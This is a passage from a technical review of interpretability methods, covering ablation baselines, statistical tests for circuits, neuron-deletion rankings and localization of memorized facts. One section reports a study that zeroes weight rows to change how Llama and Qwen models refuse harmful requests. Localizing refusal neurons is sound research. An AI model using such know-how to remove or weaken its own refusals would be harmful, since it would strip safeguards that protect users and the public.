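Recent work has not settled on one default ablation, but replacing activations with their averages is common. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses averages throughout, both for ablating everything outside a circuit and for ablating the circuit itself. Gao and colleagues also use them in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), but acknowledge that averages can take a model outside its normal range and remove variation that it relies on. They tried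 a stricter test that replaces activations with values from other inputs, but it was much harder for circuits to pass. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use contrasting prompts, and they also tried trained optimal constants for finding circuits.

Some researchers now repeat their main tests with a second replacement value. Li and Subramani use zeros and check with averages, while *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, uses averages and checks with zeros. The zeros gave more variable results. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, zeroing all heads except one comparison group preserved most of the accuracy, yet zeroing that group reduced accuracy much less than zeroing the circuit. The study suggests that the group is redundant, or that zeroing the other heads had removed interference. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects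 in Transformers* (2026) routinely tests a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

Repeating a test with a different replacement value can overturn its result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs they came from than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when ablated components were given values from other prompts, but in none when they were given averages, and it vanished with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the replacement values and not from specialized circuits.

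Other results stay the same under different ablations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum. With a few heads ablated, the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value chosen for each prompt.

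## Task circuits against random circuits and other tasks' circuits

A drop in accuracy after ablation means little without a comparison, whichever value replaces the ablated component, because removing parts with no special connection to the task also makes a model worse. Li and Subramani found this in OLMo-2-1B, a small open model with 272 heads and MLP blocks. Near the end of its training, the model answered 93–98% of MIB's color questions correctly. Ablating a circuit taken from the top 30% of components lowered this to 28–30%, while ablating random components of the same number and types lowered it to 38–63%. With a circuit from the top 10%, ablating random components lowered accuracy just as much as ablating the circuit.

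Tests that keep the circuit and ablate the rest also need a baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt, reports that random circuits score about 0.1–0.2 on two sets of exam questions, rather than the 0 one might expect. The edges outside the circuit get about the same score. On these questions, a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 would be no better than a random one.

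Random circuits can also be too easy to beat. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for the concept of being alive with circuits made of randomly sampled edges. When the real circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, random circuits of the same size were 86–94 percentage points less faithful in four models, so they recovered essentially nothing. This is expected because information has to travel from the input to the output along an unbroken path, and a small random sample of edges contains few such paths.

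A matched control is a random set of components with the same size and mix of types as the circuit, and it is harder to beat than an unmatched one. A circuit of 20 heads and 5 MLP blocks, for example, is compared with 20 random heads and 5 random blocks. Where circuits contain only heads, as in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, matching the number is enough. Otherwise the mix matters too, because removing an MLP block usually does more damage than removing a head. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 28 of the 700 components are MLP blocks, so a random draw of 70 components would contain about three of them, whereas EAP-IG's 70-component circuits for addition contain all 28.

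### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns such comparisons into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. Two of these circuits belong to small transformers compiled from programs, one that computes the proportion of "x" characters and one that reverses a short sequence.

Researchers found the other four circuits in trained models. Two are in GPT-2 small: the indirect-object circuit and the "greater than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The docstring circuit is in a four-layer attention-only model. The induction circuit, in a two-layer attention-only model, continues repeated text, for example by adding "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

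In the table, C is the circuit under test, M the full model and R a random circuit. A bar over a circuit (C̄, R̄) means everything outside it, and s is the score on the task, such as a logit difference. F is the average squared difference between a circuit's score and the model's, so a lower F means a more faithful circuit.

| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Null hypothesis | The circuit passes if the data |
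|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the model about as often as the model outscores it | P(s(C) > s(M)) is between 0.4 and 0.6 | do not reject it |
| Independence | Leave nothing outside it whose score is related to the model's | s(C̄) and s(M) are independent | do not reject it |
| Minimality | Contain only edges that matter more than random additions | P(δ(e) > δ(added edge)) > 0.9 for each edge e | do not reject it for any edge |
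| Sufficiency | Be more faithful than random circuits | P(F(C) < F(R)) ≤ 0.9 | reject it |
| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than random circuits do | P(F(C̄) > F(R̄)) ≤ 0.9 | reject it |

In the minimality test, δ(e) is the average change in the circuit's score when edge e is removed. To measure this change for an edge that doesn't matter, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the edges the path had added. They repeated this 10,000 times for the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. Because the test covers every edge in the circuit, they divided the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of edges.

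For the last two tests, Shi and colleagues built each random circuit from random walks through the model's graph, from the input to the output, adding paths until the circuit had the required number of edges. This avoids the broken paths that result from sampling edges at random. They drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit must beat at least 96 of them. Beating 95 isn't enough, because a circuit that is better than exactly 90% of random circuits would beat 95 or more about 6% of the time.

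Making the random circuits larger makes the test harder. The sufficiency column gives a random-circuit size at which the task circuit was still significantly more faithful than the random circuits.

| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Sufficiency: size of random circuits beaten | Necessity: random circuits from outside C | Necessity: random circuits from the whole model |
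|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" | Hand-built | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
| Reversal | Hand-built | Pass | Pass | Pass | – | – | – |
| Induction | Discovered | Fail | Pass | Pass | 30% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass | Pass |
| Greater than | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Fail | 90% of the model | Pass | Pass |
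| Docstring | Discovered | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 30% of the model | Pass | Fail |

The paper contradicts itself on whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The main text counts it as a pass, but the appendix lists only the induction circuit and the hand-built ones as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring edges are significant.

No discovered circuit passed the equivalence test. The indirect-object circuit outscored the model on 24% of the inputs, and the other three on 3–10%. The test counts how often a circuit outscores the model but ignores the margin. A circuit that recovers 99% of the logit difference on every prompt therefore fails, because it never outscores the model, while a circuit that overshoots far on half of the prompts and falls far short on the other half passes.

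The independence test can fail a circuit because of a very weak relationship. Its statistic, which also detects nonlinear dependence, was 0.001 for the induction circuit, which passed, and for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which failed. The greater-than circuit had the most significant result, even though its statistic rounded to 0.000. These values aren't strictly comparable across tasks, but the verdict seems to depend partly on how precisely the data can measure a small dependence. Both this test and the equivalence test are easier to pass with little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a bad circuit.

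The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. In the indirect-object circuit, faithfulness rose and fell as more edges were removed, as expected in a circuit whose heads partly counteract each other.

Beating random circuits that contain 90% of the model's edges is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a behavior needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit that includes each edge with probability 0.9 contains all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 50), so nearly every random circuit of this size is missing something important. Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive a stricter prediction. If a behavior really depends on one circuit, a random circuit should be as faithful as that circuit only when it contains the whole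 circuit. The induction circuit fit this prediction better than the docstring circuit did, although the two had similar results in the sufficiency test.

In the necessity results for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, ablating the whole model had less effect than ablating the circuit alone when the ablation used values from contrasting prompts, but not when it used zeros. One possible explanation for this odd result is that patching the whole model gives its output on the contrasting prompt, where the logit difference between the two original names may be near 0. Patching only the circuit leaves in place any outside components that oppose the answer, and these can push the difference below 0, further from its normal value. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

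### Reuse, necessity and specificity

A circuit can beat its random controls without being specific to its task. If every task depends on the same components, ablating them will reduce performance on all of them. Li and Subramani therefore compared each task's circuit with other tasks' circuits as well as with a matched control.

The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", indirect object identification, MIB's color questions, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC. The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), plus Qwen3 (4 billion).

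For each task, they scored all heads and MLP blocks on 1,000 examples and took the top 10% on each example. The task circuit S consists of the components that made the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did this with both EAP-IG and RelP, then repeated everything with single MLP neurons in place of heads and blocks. They measured all accuracies on 200 separate examples, with the ablated parts set to zero.

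Three numbers summarize a circuit. Reuse is the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over the examples:

reuse = average over examples i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If four examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b} and {a, d}, the task circuit is {a, b}. It covers all of two example circuits and half of the other two, so the reuse is 75%.

Necessity compares the task circuit with a matched control drawn from the components outside it:

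necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If removing the control lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, and removing the circuit instead lowers it to 20%, the necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5.

The specificity gap compares the circuit with those of the other five tasks:

specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

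If addition loses 60 points when its own circuit is removed, and 50, 55, 60, 60 and 65 points when each of five other tasks' circuits is removed instead, the average loss from the other circuits is 58 points and the gap is 60 − 58 = 2 points.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity, zeros | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
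| Mean necessity, averages | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Mean specificity gap, zeros | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Mean specificity gap, averages | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. Ablating a neuron circuit hurts its own task far more than other tasks, but few neurons recur across examples.

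The overlap between circuits explains much of this. The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks have an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In the Gemma models, the index ranges from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects are identical, so ablating one is the same as ablating the other. Neuron circuits hardly overlap, except for those of the two ARC sets, which contain the same kind of question.

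RelP's average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap was 13.1 and 13.7 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1. The neuron gaps fall to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP when each example's circuit contains the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%.

High reuse is weaker evidence than it looks. A ranking that ignored the input would have a reuse of 100%. But if each example's circuit were random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, so even 3.9% is far above chance. In OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when the model was still near chance on addition, the color questions and ARC, so a model can evidently have a very consistent circuit for a task it can't do. Counting only components that recur in at least 95% of the examples, reuse was 44–67% in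 that period and 0–26% over most of the later training.

### The exceptions

Boolean logic has low necessity at both levels, despite high reuse of its components. Four of the five models get only 57–72% of the expressions right, and guessing gives 50%, so ablation has little room to lower their accuracy. Qwen3 gets 88% right, which leaves more room.

The indirect-object task has a necessary component circuit, but ablating its neuron circuit leaves accuracy unchanged. One reason is that neuron circuits can't include attention heads, which perform most of the known computation for this task. An experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests another. Ablating the 256 features that most examples share left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. A fall of 12 makes the name about 160,000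 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from example to example. Selecting only components that recur across examples can therefore exclude the ones that perform the task.

Addition's circuit, unlike most of the others, has components that matter much more to its own task than to other tasks. Li and Subramani took the components that appear in the circuit of every example of a task and split them, for each pair of tasks, into those that both circuits share and those that only one contains. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components found in only one circuit mostly harmed other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task. But ablating those found only in addition's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition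 and 25% on the other tasks.

### The mean-ablation repeat and sparse features

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment, replacing the zeros with average activations over the target task's contrasting inputs. The accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for component circuits, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neuron circuits. The clearest change was in RelP's neuron circuits for the two Llama models, where necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other. The difference between components and neurons became slightly larger.

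Sparse-autoencoder features might have combined the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. In Gemma-2-2B they didn't. The table shows the EAP-IG results for this model, with the gap as a percentage of each task's normal accuracy:

| Unit | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% on every task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

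Most of the difference in reuse between neurons and features comes from addition, where reuse rises from 4% for neurons to 41% for features. The main advantage of features is that their circuits are smaller, averaging 226 members against 2,242 for neurons, with about the same necessity and specificity. Larger autoencoders often split a feature into several narrower ones, which could lower reuse, but autoencoders four times as large gave similar values on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked. These results cover only one model, because the others would have required training new autoencoders for every layer.

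### When the control runs out of MLP blocks

Some component circuits contain so many MLP blocks that too few are left for a matched control. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG's circuit for addition consists of 24 of them and no heads. A matched control needs 24 blocks from outside the circuit, but only two are left. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 blocks, so the control can't contain any. In these cases, the necessity score partly reflects that MLP blocks matter more than heads, which would be true of almost any selection of blocks.

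RelP's circuits in the Gemma models contain half of the blocks or fewer, so exact matching is possible. Their average necessity is 0.11 and 0.08, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for EAP-IG. This fits the suspicion that the control inflates EAP-IG's result, although RelP may instead have missed some important blocks.

Large circuits also make a specificity gap hard to detect. A model without 24 of its 26 MLP blocks probably can't do any of the tasks, and accuracy can't fall below zero. If removing any of the circuits makes the model fail every task, each task loses about the same amount of accuracy whichever circuit we remove, so the gap is close to zero even if the circuits contain some task-specific parts.

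Smaller circuits would be a better test. When Li and Subramani took only the top 1% of components (3 to 12 per example), the addition circuit was specific in most models. At 5% and above, component circuits were mostly unspecific again. But even at 5%, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, so this range of sizes doesn't remove the problem.

### Shared machinery or failed attribution

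Li and Subramani suggest that circuits for different tasks may overlap because the model uses the same components for many tasks. For instance, a model that learns from examples in its prompt has to apply the same retrieval steps to new content. On this view, attribution has worked correctly, and the shared components are worth studying in their own right.

The large drops after ablating the shared components suggest that these components matter and that attribution didn't select them arbitrarily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. One head sends most of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, whatever the task. Another attends to the words relevant to each task. At the end of the prompt, it places 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in the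 indirect-object task. This head seems to perform the same general-purpose operation in several tasks.

The neuron results count against a strong version of the defense. Two tasks may use different neurons in the same MLP block, and so share a location but not a computation. Earlier researchers found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit also serve a task about colored objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that the same overlap would appear if every task needed those components, and they found overlap even between unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions.

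Zero-ablating the shared components can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes everything the components do. A better test would replace their values with those from the contrasting prompt, an option Li and Subramani mention. In the color questions, the contrasting prompt only reorders the answer choices, so the replacement should leave general text processing intact. If the model switches to the other answer, the shared components carry information that decides this task. If little changes, they are probably either components the model needs for any text or mistakes by the attribution method. Exact patching of single components on the same prompts could help identify the mistakes, but it would miss backup components.

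Showing that two tasks share an operation also requires exchanging activations between them. Suppose a head looks up the relevant word in both addition and the indirect-object task. Moving its signal for "the second item" from one prompt to the other should make the model choose the second item there too. If the output merely gets worse, the two tasks probably use the head differently.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closest to this comparison, but within a single task. The model has to copy a token from an earlier sequence, and the paper extracts separate circuits for rare and common tokens. The circuits differ in structure, but edges found only for one frequency range also work for the others. A common core recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest of five Pythia models. Exchanging activations between the ranges also shows that their internal representations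 are interchangeable. This is good evidence that the different circuits perform the same computation.

The paper also tests whether its method could have found a real difference. It trains small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue determines whether the model must copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablations first confirmed that the rules depend on different groups of components, and the circuit comparison also found the difference. Li and Subramani's near-zero specificity gaps would be more convincing with a similar positive control, where the gap should be large.

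Comparing edges instead of components may also help. Two tasks can use the same heads and blocks but connect them differently, and Li and Subramani's component circuits can't show this because they specify only which components are included. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. A component-level test can therefore miss much about the connections.

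### Gene-regulation heads in a single-cell model

A component can also match a known fact about the world even when the model doesn't depend on that component. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this in Geneformer, a transformer that reads a cell's genes ranked by activity. Biologists had hoped to learn from the model's attention which genes regulate which others.

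Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory relationships. He then set groups of heads to zero and measured how well the model's attention still predicted which genes respond when another gene is silenced. The score is the probability that a responding gene ranks above a non-responding one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Heads removed | Score |
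|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 by match with known regulation | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

None of the drops for the top heads was statistically significant, but the drop for 20 random heads was. The heads that best matched known gene regulation were more dispensable than the random ones. A simple baseline that requires no model, how much a gene's activity varies between cells, scored 0.881, much better than attention.

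If a head's output is already close to zero, setting it to zero changes almost nothing, so one cannot tell from the lack of an effect whether the model uses the head. Kendiukhov therefore measured how much each intervention changed the model's internal states and logits, a check that ablation studies often omit. All six interventions in this check changed the internal states, and removing the regulation heads changed the logits 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads are active but redundant for this prediction.

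Another possible explanation is that the ablation experiments read their predictions from the attention in layer 13, which has the same score as the normal result, 0.704. If so, removing anything after that point could not affect the result. This would explain why removing all heads in layer 14, or the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, while removing the MLP block in layer 8 lowered it. The match with known regulation is strongest in the later layers, so many of the top heads may have been unable to affect the measured result, though they could still have changed the logits at the end of the model. A fidelity check should therefore measure the change at the point where the experiment reads its result.

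The random control is also less reliable than it appears in the table. In an earlier round of the same experiment, only one of three random draws lowered the score significantly, and the drops ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0028. The drop of 0.007 for 20 heads is larger, but random sets can evidently differ a good deal. Comparing the regulation heads with 100 random sets from the same layers would show whether they are unusually dispensable or whether the one random set happened to include an important head.

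## Neuron rankings tested by removing the neurons

Random heads are a fair control only if they come from the same layers as the heads being tested. The choice of layers matters even more for neurons, because one ranking compares hundreds of thousands of them across the whole model. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven rankings on five language models by deleting the neurons each ranking selected and measuring the damage.

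They delete single rows of weight matrices without retraining the model afterward. A linear layer computes y = Wx + b, and each row of W produces one number in the output y. Setting the row and its bias to zero makes that number zero on every input. The rows come from the attention and MLP matrices of every block, which gives 376,832 rows in the smallest model and 3.5 million in the largest. In these models, an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each from its own row, so zeroing either row makes the activation zero.

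Three of the rankings use attribution. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, the family RelP belongs to) starts from the model's prediction loss, integrated gradients use 16 steps from zero, and a consensus ranking averages the ranks from these two. The other four rankings use the average size of a row's output (activation size), the average size of its weights, its weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs, and random numbers. The ranking that multiplies weights by input size adapts Wanda, a method for pruning single weights.

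### Rows the model can spare

In the first audit, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows that each ranking placed last and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table shows perplexity with 30% of the rows zeroed. Lower is better, because a good ranking places the least important rows last.

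| Ranking | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 16.5 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Random | 548,000 | 102,000 | 762,000 | 7.2 million | 3.2 billion |
| Weight size | 364,000 | 48,000 | 1.1 million | 7.4 million | 317,000 |
| Weights times inputs | 359,000 | 347,000 | 360,000 | 19.5 million | 907,000 |
| Activation size | 94,000 | 90,000 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 188 million |
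| LRP | 288 | 599 | 830 | 724 | 514 |
| Integrated gradients | 603 | 993 | 98 | 229 | 135 |
| Consensus | 149 | 120 | 66 | 187 | 141 |

Attribution wins every perplexity comparison here, but none of these models works well after the neurons are removed. The average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on eight standard tests fell from 0.671 to 0.392 with the consensus ranking. With LRP it fell to 0.292, below the 0.316 of random removal, even though LRP's perplexity was far lower (830 versus 762,000).

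Smaller cuts can leave the models usable. With 5% of the rows zeroed, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B was 12.6 for the consensus ranking, 13.3 for integrated gradients and 4,175 for activation size. Activation size worked best on Gemma, where zeroing the 10% of rows with the smallest activations did not change perplexity, while using the attribution rankings raised it from 19 to between 36 and 57.

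Comparing attribution with random row removal makes attribution look better than it should, partly because random removal silences more MLP neurons. An MLP neuron survives only if both of its rows are kept. When we zero 30% of the rows at random, the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so random removal silences about half of the MLP neurons. A ranking that gives both rows of a neuron similar scores, as LRP's usual rule for products does, silences only about 30% of them if it removes rows evenly.

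Eswar and colleagues also removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as LRP had. This gave a perplexity of 459 on Llama 3.1 8B, better than the 830 from LRP's own rows, and 649 against 724 on Qwen3. LRP's large advantage over random removal therefore came from choosing the right layers, and its choice of rows within them was slightly worse than chance. The paper compares this control only with the consensus ranking, which beats it. Integrated gradients easily passed the same test, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for random rows on Llama and 229 against 3,239 on Qwen3.

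### Rows the model needs

Eswar and colleagues then zeroed the top rows of each ranking, which should do the most damage if the ranking is good. They subtracted the first audit's perplexity from the resulting perplexity and called the difference the validity gap. In their view, the subtraction cancels the general effect of deleting so many rows, because both audits delete the same number.

At 30%, the subtraction cancels almost nothing. For integrated gradients on Llama 3.1 8B, the two perplexities are 1.4 million and 98, so the gap is about 1.4 million. Perplexities this large are also weak evidence of importance. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would have a perplexity of about 128,000, and any model far above that is broken. The random ranking shows how noisy this range is. Its top and bottom rows are both random, yet on Gemma removing them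 gave perplexities of 148 million and 3.2 billion.

Removing 5% is more informative. Random removal left three of the five models with a perplexity of about 100 or less, while removing the top rows of any attribution ranking raised it above 250,000 in every model. Ranking by activation size also did well. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the most active 5% raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 611,000 for LRP and 653,000 for integrated gradients.

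Rows with large outputs usually matter, which fits the good deletion and insertion curves of heads ranked by activation size. But except on Gemma, many rows with small outputs matter too, and ranking by size puts them among the rows to discard.

### Rows that carry a behavior

A ranking can find rows that matter for text in general but miss those behind a particular behavior. Eswar and colleagues' second, harder audit used the refusal of harmful requests in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. The attribution rankings scored rows by how strongly they favored compliance over refusal at the start of the answer. Scores were higher for rows that did this more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, with a penalty for rows that ordinary text needs. If such a ranking is right, zeroing its top rows should make the model refuse more harmful prompts but few harmless ones.

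The table gives the share of 500 harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused after the neurons were removed. Before the removal, the share was 0.488 for prompts about hate and 0.024 for prompts about legal matters.

| Topic | LRP | Integrated gradients | Random | Activation size | Random rows from LRP's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.824 | 0.844 | 0.384 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.298 | 0.080 | 0.264 |
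| Adult content | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 0.742 | 0.576 | 0.120 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 0.480 | 0.540 | 0.066 | 0.036 | 0.005 |

This time LRP clearly beat random rows from the same layers, a control it had failed to beat in the first audit. Eswar and colleagues chose the best of 36 settings for each attribution ranking, which raises its scores somewhat. But neighboring settings scored within about 0.1 to 0.2 of the best, and the gaps to the control are at least 0.46.

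The comparison with activation size is less fair. Activation size has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a row favors refusal or compliance, and the paper subtracted the values on harmless prompts only for attribution. A better baseline would have been the change in a row's activation between harmful and harmless prompts.

Removing the selected rows also affected other behavior. On a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from about 0.30 to between 0.57 and 0.88. Accuracy on school mathematics was 0.51 before the removal. Removing the rows for hate and crime lowered it by between 0.22 and 0.34, and removing the rows LRP selected for medical and legal prompts, which made up 10% of the total, lowered it to zero. LRP and integrated gradients also selected mostly different rows, yet removing either set changed the targeted behavior. Eswar and colleagues therefore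 claim only that the rows are sufficient to change the behavior, not that they are necessary or unique.

### Sentences written into known neurons

Neither audit has a correct answer to compare the rankings with. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created one in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by writing new information into known neurons. They used 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models trained on older data. For each sentence, they picked 1% of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorized the sentence. Each localization method then selected 1% of the neurons in each layer.

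The table shows recall, the percentage of the chosen neurons that the method found. The second number in each cell comes from a harder version with 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mask, nearly all-or-nothing | 49.5 / 56.4 | 29.7 / 47.5 | 34.3 / 48.5 | 36.8 / 46.4 |
| Trained mask, gradual | 48.1 / 58.9 | 19.3 / 35.4 | 37.0 / 48.3 | 39.9 / 48.5 |
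| Ablating each neuron alone | 24.9 / 54.1 | 4.1 / 14.3 | 10.6 / 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 / 53.5 | 4.3 / 13.8 | 11.6 / 18.0 | 12.8 / 29.3 |
| Activation size | 3.0 / 11.1 | 2.1 / 7.5 | 7.8 / 21.6 | 7.9 / 34.0 |
| Random | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.1 |

Every method beat chance, and a good choice of layers can't explain this because all methods select the same share of neurons from each layer. But when the sentence was stored in 1% of the largest model's neurons, integrated gradients missed 87% of those neurons. Ablating each neuron alone did about as poorly. The trained masks did much better. A mask has a multiplier for each neuron, and the multipliers are trained together so that the model can still recite the sentence with few neurons active. This accounts for how neurons work together.

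In both Pythia models, activation size beat integrated gradients when the sentence was stored in only 0.1% of the neurons. This may be partly an artifact of the test. The activation-size score multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output weights, which are the weights that training changed. Storing a whole sentence in so few neurons may require large changes to those weights, which would make the neurons easy to spot.

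Even a perfect contribution score might miss some of the neurons that training was free to change, giving it a recall below 100%. Training may have barely changed some of those neurons, and untouched neurons also help produce the sentence.

Chang and colleagues also tested passages that the models had already memorized, 505 for each Pythia model. The model had to generate the next 48 tokens of a passage from its first 32. Zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that the all-or-nothing mask selected made Pythia 6.9B forget 57.7% of the memorized tokens on average. With every method, however, the model also lost some of its other memorized passages, so the neurons were important for the target passage but not specific to it. The five methods ranked in the same overall order as in the first test, so the artificial setup seems to be a reasonable guide to natural memorization.

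### Why a successful edit proves little

Researchers have often checked a localization score by editing the location it identifies. If changing certain neurons changes the model's output about a fact, they take this as evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared localization scores with editing success directly and found that a high score did not predict where an edit would succeed. According to the paper, the earlier kind of experiment doesn't show that edits work better where the score is higher, or that an edit elsewhere would have failed.

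One reason is that an edit can write new information at many points on the way to the output. Suppose one layer recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and a later layer passes the answer on. Overwriting the later layer is enough to make the model answer "Rome". Chang and colleagues zeroed neurons instead of editing them because zeroing offers much less opportunity to produce the desired output by other means.

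The right location seems to matter more for erasing information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) wrote personal details of fictional people into known weights of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only its own 5% of the weights. Existing unlearning methods, which try to remove information from a trained model, stopped the models from giving the details but were very imprecise about which weights they changed. Attacks could then bring the details back. A simple method given the locations of the correct weights erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

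Boglioni and colleagues also explain that researchers can't use an attribution score as the correct answer in such a test, because the test would then measure only whether other methods agree with that score. Their own models avoid this problem but can't be used to test neuron rankings. The 5% consists of individual weights scattered at random, and a neuron has thousands of weights, so practically every neuron in the eligible layers contains some weights from every group.

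### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* has the best result for single neurons. Its main task is verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars", for example. For each of four sentence patterns, it scores the MLP neurons on 300 sentence pairs, each with one singular and one plural subject, and tests the top-scored neurons on 40 other pairs.

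About 200 neurons chosen by RelP score accounted for nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The preference remained when the researchers kept these neurons and replaced all the others with their averages. It fell almost to the level it has with every neuron replaced when they replaced only these neurons. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two.

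The second test is important because the first can't rule out that the effects of the neurons outside the circuit cancel out when they are all ablated together. The second test also detects backups, because they would have kept much of the preference in place.

Scoring the outputs of the MLP blocks required about 100 times as many units as scoring the activations of the neurons inside them. Integrated gradients also needed more neurons than RelP for the same quality.

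Another experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The researchers multiplied the activation of one high-scoring neuron by values between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". A similar experiment with groups of neurons is weaker evidence, because the researchers picked 23 of 257 neurons by hand and chose the multiplier for each group from a range of −4 to 4.

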